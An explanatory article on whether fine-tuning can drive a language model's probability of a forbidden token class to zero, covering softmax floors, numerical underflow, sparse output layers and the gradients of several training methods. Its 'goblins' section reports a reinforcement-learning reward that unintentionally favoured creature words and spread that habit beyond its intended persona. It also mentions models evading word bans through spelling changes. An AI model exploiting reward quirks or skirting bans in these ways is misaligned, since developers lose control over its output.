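# Can fine-tuning make a language model reliably avoid a forbidden token class?

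## What a forbidden token class is and what "reliably" can mean

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. People who build products on these models often want to ban some kinds of output entirely. A magazine may want no em dashes, a help desk no swearing, a Russian-language app no stray Latin letters, and the model's developer no working instructions for a weapon. One common approach is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples or rewards chosen for the purpose. Whether fine-tuning can eliminate the unwanted output or only make it rarer depends on how the model picks its words, what exactly the ban covers, and what counts as success.

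### How a model produces text

A model builds its output from tokens, fixed pieces of text that may each be a word, part of a word or a single byte. Its vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that a token *i* with logit *z<sub>i</sub>* gets the probability

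$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the tokens probabilities of about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. If training lowers the last logit from 0 to −5, that token's probability falls to about 0.07%, and the other two probabilities rise to make up the difference. The last token's probability stays above zero because *e* raised to any finite power is positive.

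The decoder then uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a 9% share comes up in about nine draws out of a hundred. The decoder adds the token to the text, and the process repeats. A 500-word answer takes several hundred of these steps, and forbidden output can begin at any of them.

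The logits depend on the model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training and adjust again in fine-tuning. Developers may train the model to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), to favour the better answer in a pair (preference training), or to produce answers that score well under some reward (reinforcement learning). All of these methods change the logits without adding a rule to the decoder. Their most direct effect is therefore suppression, a lower probability for the forbidden output that need not be zero. A mask, by contrast, is a decoder rule that sets the probability of chosen tokens to exactly zero, whatever their logits.

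### Tokens, strings and meanings

The forbidden class is the set of outputs the model must not produce, and it can be defined in several ways. The simplest definition is a list of token IDs, such as 4,512 and 9,087, and anyone can check the ban by looking up each output token in the list. But editors and others almost always want to ban words, phrases or punctuation marks, which are strings of characters and do not map one-to-one onto tokens.

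*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on ridding models of overused phrases, illustrates the mismatch with the word "catatonic". The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split it into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the token "cat" blocks this sequence, but also blocks every other word that starts with the same token. Banning "atonic" instead blocks other words that contain that token. The ban can also be too narrow, because the same letters can often come from a different sequence of smaller tokens. A ban on "cat" has no effect on a sequence that begins with "c". To forbid only the string, a system has to check the assembled text, so the paper's decoding method waits until the whole pattern has appeared before it acts. The paper also applies the method to sentence templates such as "It's not X, it's Y", which no list of single tokens could describe.

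Even a single character raises such questions. A vocabulary may contain several tokens that include an em dash, such as one with a space attached and one without. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite of machine-written articles, also counts two hyphens in a row as an em dash. A model that had switched from em dashes to double hyphens would fail that study's test, even though it would pass one that checked only for the em dash character.

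A class defined by meaning, such as insults, dangerous instructions or out-of-place metaphors, is harder still. No list of strings can cover it, because a writer can reword, misspell or translate almost anything. Even bans on words have this problem. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models got around such bans with small spelling changes and closely related word forms. Whether that counts as a violation depends on whether the developer meant to ban the spelling or the idea.

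Each kind of class has a different predicate, the test that determines whether an output is allowed. For tokens the predicate is a lookup, and for strings it is a text search. A computer can do both without error. For meanings the predicate is a judgement by a person or another model, and either can be wrong. A developer who bans a meaning may therefore be unsure how many violations occurred, as well as how to prevent them.

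### What "reliably" can mean

The usual measure of success is the violation rate, the share of responses that contain a member of the forbidden class. Often "reliably" means only a low violation rate on typical prompts. That is probably enough for house style, because if one answer in a thousand contains a stray dash, an editor can remove it.

When somebody wants the forbidden output and will work to get it, "reliably" has to mean a low violation rate on the worst prompt, not just a low average. If a model breaks a ban on one prompt in 10,000, but does so every time on that prompt, its average violation rate is only 0.01%, but anyone who finds the prompt can get the forbidden output every time.

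In the strictest sense, "reliably" means that the forbidden output has a probability of exactly zero for every prompt, so it cannot occur in any number of samples. Any nonzero rate is a weaker standard. At a violation rate of one in a million, a service that gives a billion answers will produce about a thousand violations. Testing alone cannot establish a probability of exactly zero, because a very small probability would also usually produce no violations in a finite number of samples.

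Any claimed rate of forbidden tokens other than exactly zero means little without the prompts, decoder and number of samples used to measure it. Two counts of em dashes in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 show how much the prompts matter. Graphite gave each model in its study one fixed prompt on 9,974 topics. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Graphite counted 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 2.92 for the previous model, Opus 5. Arena, a platform that compares models, analyzed responses from its own text service in August and September 2026 and found 0.8 per 1,000 words, down from 15.2, according to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026). Arena's rate for Opus 5.5 is more than fifty times Graphite's. Both analyses found that the dash became far rarer, but they don't support a single figure for how rare it is.

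The decoder can make as large a difference. If a model gives a forbidden token a probability of 30% at some step and another token 40%, greedy decoding never picks the forbidden one there, while plain sampling picks it about three times in ten. The number of samples also matters, because a model that breaks its ban in one response out of a thousand will get through a test of 100 responses without a violation about nine times out of ten.

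### The em dash

The em dash is the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. By 2025 many readers saw it as a sign of machine writing, and ChatGPT kept using it even when users told it not to, as Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* recounts. On 14 November 2025 (ARY News, *OpenAI finally lets users ban em dashes in ChatGPT custom instructions*), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that if users put the ban in their custom instructions, the standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every conversation, "it finally does what it's supposed to do!" He called this a "small-but-happy win" (Gizmodo, *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*). Two days earlier the company had released GPT-5.1, a model that OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) presents as better at following instructions.

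Altman's sentence reads like a promise that the dash will not appear. The company's statement on the social network Threads was more modest. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, it said that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding em dashes when users explicitly asked, but that its default output still contained them. The company was therefore claiming an improvement in avoiding a string class on prompts that included an instruction, and it gave no violation rate.

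Within a year the defaults had changed too. Druck compared 10,000 human articles with 10,000 on the same topics from each of nine models, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis put 900 English questions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can place before a user's message). According to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), the average fell from 6.4 em dashes per response in the previous version to about one dash per 20 responses. The new answers were also 43% shorter, but at the old density they would still have contained between three and four dashes each, so most of the change is in style.

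The developers have not published enough to establish whether fine-tuning caused these changes. 爱范儿 notes that Anthropic had not explained which change in training made the dashes disappear. Druck offered Franzen a guess that developers have "targeted evals" and try to remove certain habits. The figures do show that a common punctuation mark can become rare but still be present in a model's default output. At one dash in 20 responses, a million responses would contain about 50,000 dashes.

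### The goblins

The second case has a better-documented cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how its models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this very alarming at the time. These words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for the source.

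Most of ChatGPT's "goblin" mentions came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 66.7% of the mentions but only 2.5% of responses, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. Part of the explanation was its system prompt, which asked for playful language. Another part was a reward that OpenAI had used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problems without them.

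OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the creatures rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the creatures, some of the model's answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and training on that data made the creatures even more likely to appear. Fine-tuning can evidently change a word's frequency a lot without anyone intending it, even in settings where nobody applied the reward.

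OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so retiring the prompt had not been enough. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the new model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added a written instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins*). The ban appears twice in base instructions of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026).

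The exception for relevance means that the forbidden class is defined by meaning rather than by a list of words. While searching GPT-5.5's training data, OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same tic, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. An answer about pond life, for example, should mention frogs. A text search can't tell whether a use of the word is relevant, and a count of zero for "frog" would also be a failure, because the model would be avoiding legitimate uses. Paech and colleagues allow for the same problem with "tapestry", which models overuse but an essay about tapestries needs.

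The case also shows that a test can easily miss a habit. After about an hour of trying, the tester in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* could not get the GPT models to produce the word "goblin" in simple chats of one question and one answer, with or without the Codex instructions. Someone who had tried only those prompts might have concluded that the models did not have the habit.

Druck dates the overuse of "goblins" to the models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. That would fit a fix that worked once OpenAI could train a model without the faulty reward, although the range of models does not show how often each one misused the word. OpenAI said that its changes to training made goblins "less likely to over-appear or show up in inappropriate contexts", but did not promise that the word would vanish.

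## Why a softmax output layer never gives a token zero probability

The last step of a language model, softmax, computes each token's probability by dividing the exponential of its logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so if every logit is finite, every token has a positive probability. Only a logit of minus infinity would make a token's probability zero. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) gives the same reason why softmax never fully rules out an unlikely word. This is consistent with OpenAI's wording about its goblins, which was "less likely" rather than "never".

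Fine-tuning doesn't produce a logit of minus infinity. The model computes its logits by multiplying and adding finite numbers, and each training step changes the weights by a finite amount, unless the arithmetic breaks down and the model stops working. Separately from fine-tuning, a programmer can apply a mask that sets chosen logits to minus infinity. *FlashSampling* (2026), a paper on faster sampling, allows for such logits in its definitions.

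The result extends from single tokens to whole texts. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and a product of positive numbers is positive. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a ban on the token "bad". Suppose a developer samples many texts from a model, deletes every text that contains "bad", and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The new model will tend to avoid the token more than the old one did, but will still give it a positive probability at every step. Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "can never fully eliminate any sequence", and apply this to PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and DPO, a common form of preference training. They also prove a broader impossibility theorem about models that must satisfy a constraint,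 but the claim about fine-tuning requires only that the exponential in softmax is always positive.

The conclusion also applies to sequences a developer might not think to train against, such as a banned word spelled in smaller tokens than the tokenizer would normally use. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a softmax model gives every non-standard sequence some probability, usually a small one. If fine-tuning made the standard tokens for a banned word extremely rare, the other ways of spelling it would still have positive probabilities.

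### A floor under the probability

So far this shows only that the probability is positive for each prompt. It could still get arbitrarily close to zero as prompts vary. A short derivation gives a positive lower bound that holds for every prompt.

Before the output layer, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*. Each token has an output vector *w<sub>i</sub>* with the same number of entries. The token's logit is the dot product of the two vectors, which the model computes by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose that the length of *h* never exceeds *H*, that the difference between any two output vectors has a length of at most *D*, and that the layer has no output bias, a constant that some models add to each token's logit. The first assumption is reasonable because most current models rescale *h* just before the output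 layer, which limits its length whatever the prompt.

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so no token *j* can lead token *i* by more than *DH*:

$$z_j - z_i = (w_j - w_i)\cdot h \le DH$$

If *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by *e* to the power of *z<sub>i</sub>* then gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i} e^{z_j-z_i}} \ge \frac{1}{1+(V-1)e^{DH}}$$

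With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and *DH* = 30, the lower bound on each token's probability is about 9×10⁻¹⁹. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) uses a similar lower bound on softmax outputs, which follows from limits on the output matrix and on the last layer's output.

Real floors can be far smaller. If *DH* is 100 instead of 30, the same formula gives about 4×10⁻⁴⁹. Fine-tuning can also move the floor, because it changes the output vectors and may change the maximum length of the hidden vector. But some models are designed with a floor that no change of weights can lower. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the final layer of Google's Gemma 2 models replaces each logit *z* with 30 × tanh(*z*/30), which keeps every logit between −30 and 30, so no two logits can differ by more than 60. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least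 about 3×10⁻³², as long as the developer keeps the cap and the decoder doesn't rescale the logits afterwards.

These are worst-case bounds. A token's probability would equal the floor only if every other token's logit exceeded its own by the full *DH*, and its actual probability is usually much higher. If a service gave a billion 700-token answers a day, and a forbidden token had a probability of 9×10⁻¹⁹ at every step, that token would appear about once in 4,000 years. So although softmax rules out an exact zero, it allows a violation rate so low that nobody would ever see a violation. The formula doesn't show whether training gets anywhere near such a rate.

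The guaranteed minimum is even smaller for long texts. For a particular sequence of 20 tokens, it is (9×10⁻¹⁹)²⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁶¹. Fine-tuning can't eliminate that text, but a probability this small has very little practical effect. A class defined by meaning contains an enormous number of texts whose probabilities add up, so the class as a whole can be much more likely than any single text in it.

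### When the computer rounds to zero

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A positive number below a certain size rounds to zero, an effect called underflow.

Software usually computes softmax by first subtracting the largest logit from all of them. The top token then contributes *e*⁰ = 1 to the sum, and a token *g* logits behind it contributes *e*⁻ᵍ. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, explain that the subtraction prevents numbers from becoming too large to store. It doesn't prevent the small ones from vanishing. They list the smallest positive number in each common format, and its logarithm shows roughly how far a token can trail before it disappears:

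| Number format | Smallest positive number | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 5.96×10⁻⁸ | −16.6 |
| bfloat16 | 9.18×10⁻⁴¹ | −92.2 |
| 32-bit | 1.40×10⁻⁴⁵ | −103 |
| 64-bit | 4.94×10⁻³²⁴ | −744 |

With ordinary rounding, any value less than half the smallest positive number a format can represent becomes zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to a token's probability when its logit is about 104 below the highest. Blanchard and colleagues call such underflow harmless because the lost term is too small to affect the sum. That is right for accuracy, which is their concern, but the lost term matters to a developer who wants to ban that token. If the decoder samples from the rounded probabilities, it can't pick the token at that step.

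When a softmax does output an exact zero, the zero comes from rounding and depends on the implementation. With the same model and prompt, a token whose logit is 20 below the highest rounds to zero in half precision but keeps a probability of up to about two in a billion in 32-bit arithmetic. Half precision also rounds every other token that far below to zero, including rare words that the developer wants to keep. In Gemma 2 the gap never exceeds 60, so a 32-bit softmax applied directly to its capped logits never rounds any token to zero. Ordinary training is not designed to produce the gap of about 104 at which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and a gap that wide on one prompt may be much narrower on another.

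Underflow does occur in working models, in the softmax that attention layers use to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, studied models that subtract a penalty from these attention scores in proportion to distance. They calculated that in a layer with 16 attention heads, about 36% of the weights for a token at position 2,048 would round to zero in bfloat16, and they confirmed the effect in three published models. These zeros were unintended, and a small code change that limits the penalty prevents them. When the researchers trained small models with this limit, benchmark performance didn't measurably change. Output logits have no penalty that grows with distance, so these figures can't show how often a forbidden token would underflow, but they do show that such a zero has little to do with what a model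 has learned.

A decoder can also sample tokens without computing softmax, by adding random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. *FlashSampling* restates the classical theorem that this method picks tokens with exactly the softmax probabilities. The method never computes a probability that could round to zero, even for a token 110 logits behind the top one, but computed noise has a maximum, while true Gumbel noise does not. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* that this maximum is about 16.6 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic and about 36.7 in 64-bit. A 32-bit sampler will therefore almost never pick a token that trails by much more than 17 logits.

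Zheng and colleagues found that the sampler's numerical precision visibly affects masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanked-out tokens instead of working from left to right. Changing the sampler from 32-bit to 64-bit raised the text's entropy, a measure of its variety, from 5.17 to 5.66. When they imposed the 32-bit limit on the 64-bit noise, the entropy fell to 5.12, so the missing extreme values were the cause. They saw no notable problem in ordinary left-to-right models. *GRAFT* (2026) tested the standard sampling function in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, with 400,000 draws from an artificial distribution. Unlikely tokens as a group came up 0.993 times as often as they should have, which is within the margin of error. This suggests that the function samples the tail as a whole correctly, but 400,000 draws are far too few to check a single token with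 a probability of one in a billion.

In JAX, another such library, a setting controls the limit. According to the documentation, 32-bit sampling in the default mode is biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷. A "high" mode lowers that limit to about 10⁻¹⁴ but roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. A developer who relied on the default mode to keep out a forbidden token could lose that protection if a colleague changed the setting, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

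### Output layers that can learn an exact zero

Softmax is not the only way to turn scores into probabilities, and some of the alternatives do give exact zeros. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, explain the difference by treating each method as the solution to an optimisation problem. Softmax picks the probabilities *q* that maximise

$$\sum_i q_i z_i - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

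The first term is larger when tokens with high logits get more of the probability. The second term, the entropy, is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. Each token contributes −*q* log *q* to the entropy, and the slope of this contribution, −1 − log *q*, rises to infinity as *q* approaches zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability to a token that has none therefore always raises the total, however low the token's logit, so the maximum gives every token some probability.

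Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, replaces the entropy term with a quadratic one, −½ Σ *q<sub>i</sub>*². The slope of this term is zero at *q* = 0, so a token with a low enough logit isn't worth any probability. The solution is

$$q_i = \max(0,\; z_i - \eta)$$

with the threshold η chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If two tokens have logits 2 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or about 0.88, and the second 0.12. Under sparsemax, if only the first token is above the threshold η, its probability, 2 − η, must be 1, so η = 1. The second logit is below 1, which confirms the assumption, so the second token's probability is exactly 0. If the first logit drops to 0.5, the same assumption gives η = −0.5, but the second logit is above that, so the assumption fails. With both tokens above the threshold, η = −0.25 and the probabilities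 are 0.75 and 0.25, so the second token now has a nonzero probability even though its logit hasn't changed.

Peters and colleagues placed softmax and sparsemax in a family called entmax, which has a parameter α. Softmax has α = 1, sparsemax has α = 2, and every α above 1 allows exact zeros. A token is guaranteed zero probability if its logit is at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest logit. This margin is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for α = 1.5 and 10 for α = 1.1. It grows without limit as α approaches 1, which also shows why softmax never gives a token zero probability.

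These layers work in practice. Peters and colleagues trained models to inflect words, such as turning "draw" into "drawn". In the setting with the most training data, average accuracy rose from 93.15% with softmax to 94.59% with sparsemax. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) used entmax for open-ended writing in *Sparse Text Generation*, so their model learned during training which tokens to give zero probability. They found that its stories and dialogue repeated themselves less than text from decoders that cut off unlikely tokens after an ordinary softmax.

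A learned zero probability holds only for the current text, because the model recomputes the threshold from the logits at each step and the forbidden token may not always fall below it. Martins and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the number of possible next words should be small in some contexts and large in others, but it makes a ban less reliable because a new prompt can lift the forbidden token above the threshold. In Peters and colleagues' example for "draw", the best model gave exactly three of all possible strings a nonzero probability, and one of them was the incorrect "drawed".

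Training also does little to move a wrong token's logit well below the threshold. Under the entmax loss, the gradient on that logit equals the token's current probability, so it becomes zero as soon as the probability does, even if the logit is only just below the threshold. Fine-tuning an entmax model can therefore give a forbidden token exactly zero probability on the training examples, which softmax can't do, but showing that the probability is zero on every other prompt would require a separate argument.

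An entmax model can also mistakenly give zero probability to a word that belongs in a legitimate text, and then it can't write that text. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts real text, becomes infinite after a single such word, so Martins and colleagues had to devise other measures to evaluate their models.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Some tokens can never have the highest logit because of where their output vectors lie. These are the only tokens that a model with a softmax output layer can exclude for every prompt, and it excludes them only under greedy decoding.

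Each token's output vector is a point in space. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all; for three points on a page, it is a triangle. Any point inside the hull is a weighted average of the corners. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden vector, so the logit of a token inside the hull is the same weighted average of the corner tokens' logits. It therefore can't exceed the highest of them, whatever the prompt. For example, if a token lies at the centre of a triangle whose corners have logits of 3, 1 and −4, its logit is 0.

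Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 published models for tokens that no hidden vector can rank first. Their method also handles an output bias. For each token, a fast search tried to find a hidden vector that ranks it first. If that failed, a slower exact method either found one or proved that none existed. They found no such tokens in the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, but found some in 13 of the 143 translation models. All 13 came from a single collection of 32 models.

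Nearly all the affected tokens were rare fragments or stray characters. Only two were recognisable word stems, one of them "erecti", which came mainly from misspellings and rare forms in clinical text. Affected tokens are scarce partly because the output vectors have so many dimensions. On a flat page, a point can easily fall inside a triangle, but in hundreds of dimensions a point can stick out in so many directions that almost every token is a corner. In a test with 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues no longer expected to find any inside tokens beyond about 30 dimensions, and the models they searched had between 256 and 1,024. An em dash or a common swear word is therefore very unlikely to be an inside token by chance.

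A developer could replace the forbidden token's output vector with an average of several other tokens' vectors. In a model without an output bias, greedy decoding would then never choose that token on any prompt, leaving aside exact ties. This would be a direct edit to the weights, and fine-tuning has no particular tendency to produce it. The edit also would not affect other tokens that spell the same string.

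It also doesn't offer much protection when the decoder samples. Suppose the three corner tokens have logits of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the token at the centre has a logit of 0. If these are the only four tokens, softmax gives the central one a probability of about 24%, which is how often plain sampling will pick it.

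## How training objectives push a token's probability down, and why they stop

Softmax keeps every token's probability above zero, but violation rates can still be too low for anyone to notice. How close a model gets to such rates depends on its training. Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the model is from doing what the developer wants. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to a forbidden token's logit measures how strongly a step pushes that logit down. Under all the common objectives, this push weakens as training succeeds.

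### Supervised training on filtered text

The simplest approach is to delete every text that contains the forbidden token and train the model to imitate the rest. At each position the loss is −log *p* for the token that actually comes next. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the gradient on each logit as the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token. A forbidden token never comes next in filtered text, so the gradient on its logit is its own probability *p*. Training therefore pushes down a forbidden token with a probability of 5% fifty times as strongly as one with a probability of 0.1%.

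If the filter misses some violations, the forbidden token still comes next in a share *q* of the training texts with a given context. If the model gives the token probability *p* in that context, the average gradient is *p* − *q*, so training stops pushing the probability down when it reaches *q*.

These gradients apply to the positions in the training text, but all contexts share the same weights, so training also changes the probabilities the model assigns to other text. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model only on the preferred answers from a dataset of answer pairs, and the rejected answers also became more likely. Ren found that rephrasings of a training answer became more likely at first and less likely later, while strings of random words became less likely throughout. His explanation is that learning an answer raises the probability of similar answers, and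 that this effect weakens once the model has learned the answer well. Early training on dash-free text could therefore make similar answers with dashes more likely.

### Unlikelihood training

A developer can also penalise the forbidden token directly. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, did this to stop models repeating themselves. Their loss for an unwanted token with probability *p* is −log(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The gradient on the token's logit *z* is the slope of the loss with respect to *p*, times the slope of softmax with respect to *z*:

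$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[-\log(1-p)\right] = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p$$

This is the same push as with filtered text, but the developer can apply it at any position, whatever the training text contains there, and can multiply it by a chosen weight.

The gradient also determines how fast the probability falls. Suppose that training adjusts the logit directly with step size η and that the other logits stay fixed. Each step lowers the logit by η*p*, which lowers a small *p* by about η*p*². The reciprocal 1/*p* therefore rises by about η at each step, so after *n* steps

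$$p_n \approx \frac{1}{1/p_0 + \eta n}$$

With a starting probability of 5% and a step size of 0.1, the token's probability falls to about 0.85% after 1,000 steps, 0.1% after 10,000 and 0.01% after 100,000. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps, and no finite number of steps brings the probability to zero. Reaching 9×10⁻¹⁹, the softmax floor for 100,000 tokens and *DH* = 30, would take about 10¹⁹ steps. The unlikelihood loss also raises the other logits a little, but when *p* is small this at most doubles the rate at which it falls.

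The same law appears in logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. With the other logits fixed, −log(1 − *p*) is the loss that logistic regression uses. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a result for data that some setting of the weights can classify without error. Under ordinary gradient descent, the loss falls as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, while the weights grow only as the logarithm of *t*. No finite weights bring the loss to zero. The proof covers linear models and a restricted kind of deep network, so it suggests the rate for a whole language model but does not prove it.

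The 1/*t* rate also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so its steps don't automatically shrink as the gradient does. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam can reduce a linear classifier's loss much faster than 1/*t*. For example, if the learning rate, which scales each step, shrinks as 1/√*t*, the paper's bound on the loss falls exponentially in √*t*.

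That speed may not carry over to banning a token. Adam normally adds a constant of about 10⁻⁸ to the divisor, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this constant eventually makes Adam behave like gradient descent, though they note that training seldom lasts that long. Their result also assumes that each step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can settle on a different classifier when it processes one example at a time. In a language model, many weights also affect other tokens. If those tokens produce large gradients, Adam divides by a large number and does little to amplify the gradient that lowers the forbidden token's probability.

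### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as a preferred answer *y*⁺ without a dash and a rejected answer *y*⁻ with one. The loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, depends on how far the model has separated the two answers compared with the reference model, which is the model before this training:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

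Here π(*y*) is the probability of the whole answer, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), and β is a setting the developer chooses. The gradient raises log π(*y*⁺) and lowers log π(*y*⁻), both with the weight β/(1 + *e*^(βΔ)). As the margin Δ grows, this weight shrinks towards zero. The paper found that a version without this shrinking weight could make the model degenerate.

If the answers differ only in their last token, a comma in one and a dash in the other, the push on the dash's logit is exactly the weight β/(1 + *e*^(βΔ)). This has no factor *p*, so the push can stay strong even when the dash is rare. With β = 0.1, it falls to a tenth of its initial strength only after the odds of a dash against a comma have dropped by a factor of about 6×10¹². With β = 0.5, a factor of about 360 is enough.

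Real pairs of answers usually differ in many places, and the margin adds up all the differences. If the rejected answer is also ruder and longer, the model can widen the margin through tone and length, which also weakens the training pressure against the dash. With β = 0.1, a margin of 29 spread evenly over 100 tokens changes the relative odds at each of them by a factor of only about 1.3. Token-level methods such as FTPO and TLPO avoid this dilution by comparing individual tokens.

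If the labels always go against the dash, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the margin keeps growing, but ever more slowly. Human labels are often less consistent. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses preferences in which the worse answer sometimes wins. In that case, the best model under DPO gives an answer in the data zero probability only if the reference model does too. A softmax reference model never does, so under the best model every answer in the data keeps some probability. In the same idealised analysis, DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that appears in no pair. A dash in a context that the pairs don't cover can therefore become rarer only through shared weights, which don't always have the desired effect.

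Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to work without a reference model. It adds a penalty to the ordinary supervised loss, based on each answer's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The penalty is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right)$$

and its gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + odds(*y*⁺)/odds(*y*⁻)). If each answer is a single token, a comma or a dash, the push on the dash's logit is between one and two times this factor. With a probability of 50% for the comma and 0.1% for the dash, the factor is about 0.001, so the push is roughly proportional to the dash's probability once the dash is rare, as in unlikelihood training. In longer answers, the mean divides each token's share of the push by the answer's length, but the factor fades much more slowly. In a 100-token answer, making one dash a thousand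 times rarer lowers the mean by only about 7%.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a developer can ban an output by subtracting a fixed penalty *c* from the reward of every answer that contains it. Many methods also charge the model for moving away from the reference model, so that it doesn't gain reward by writing nonsense. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and maximise

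$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y* and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The best possible model has a simple formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the optimum. DPO starts from the same formula.

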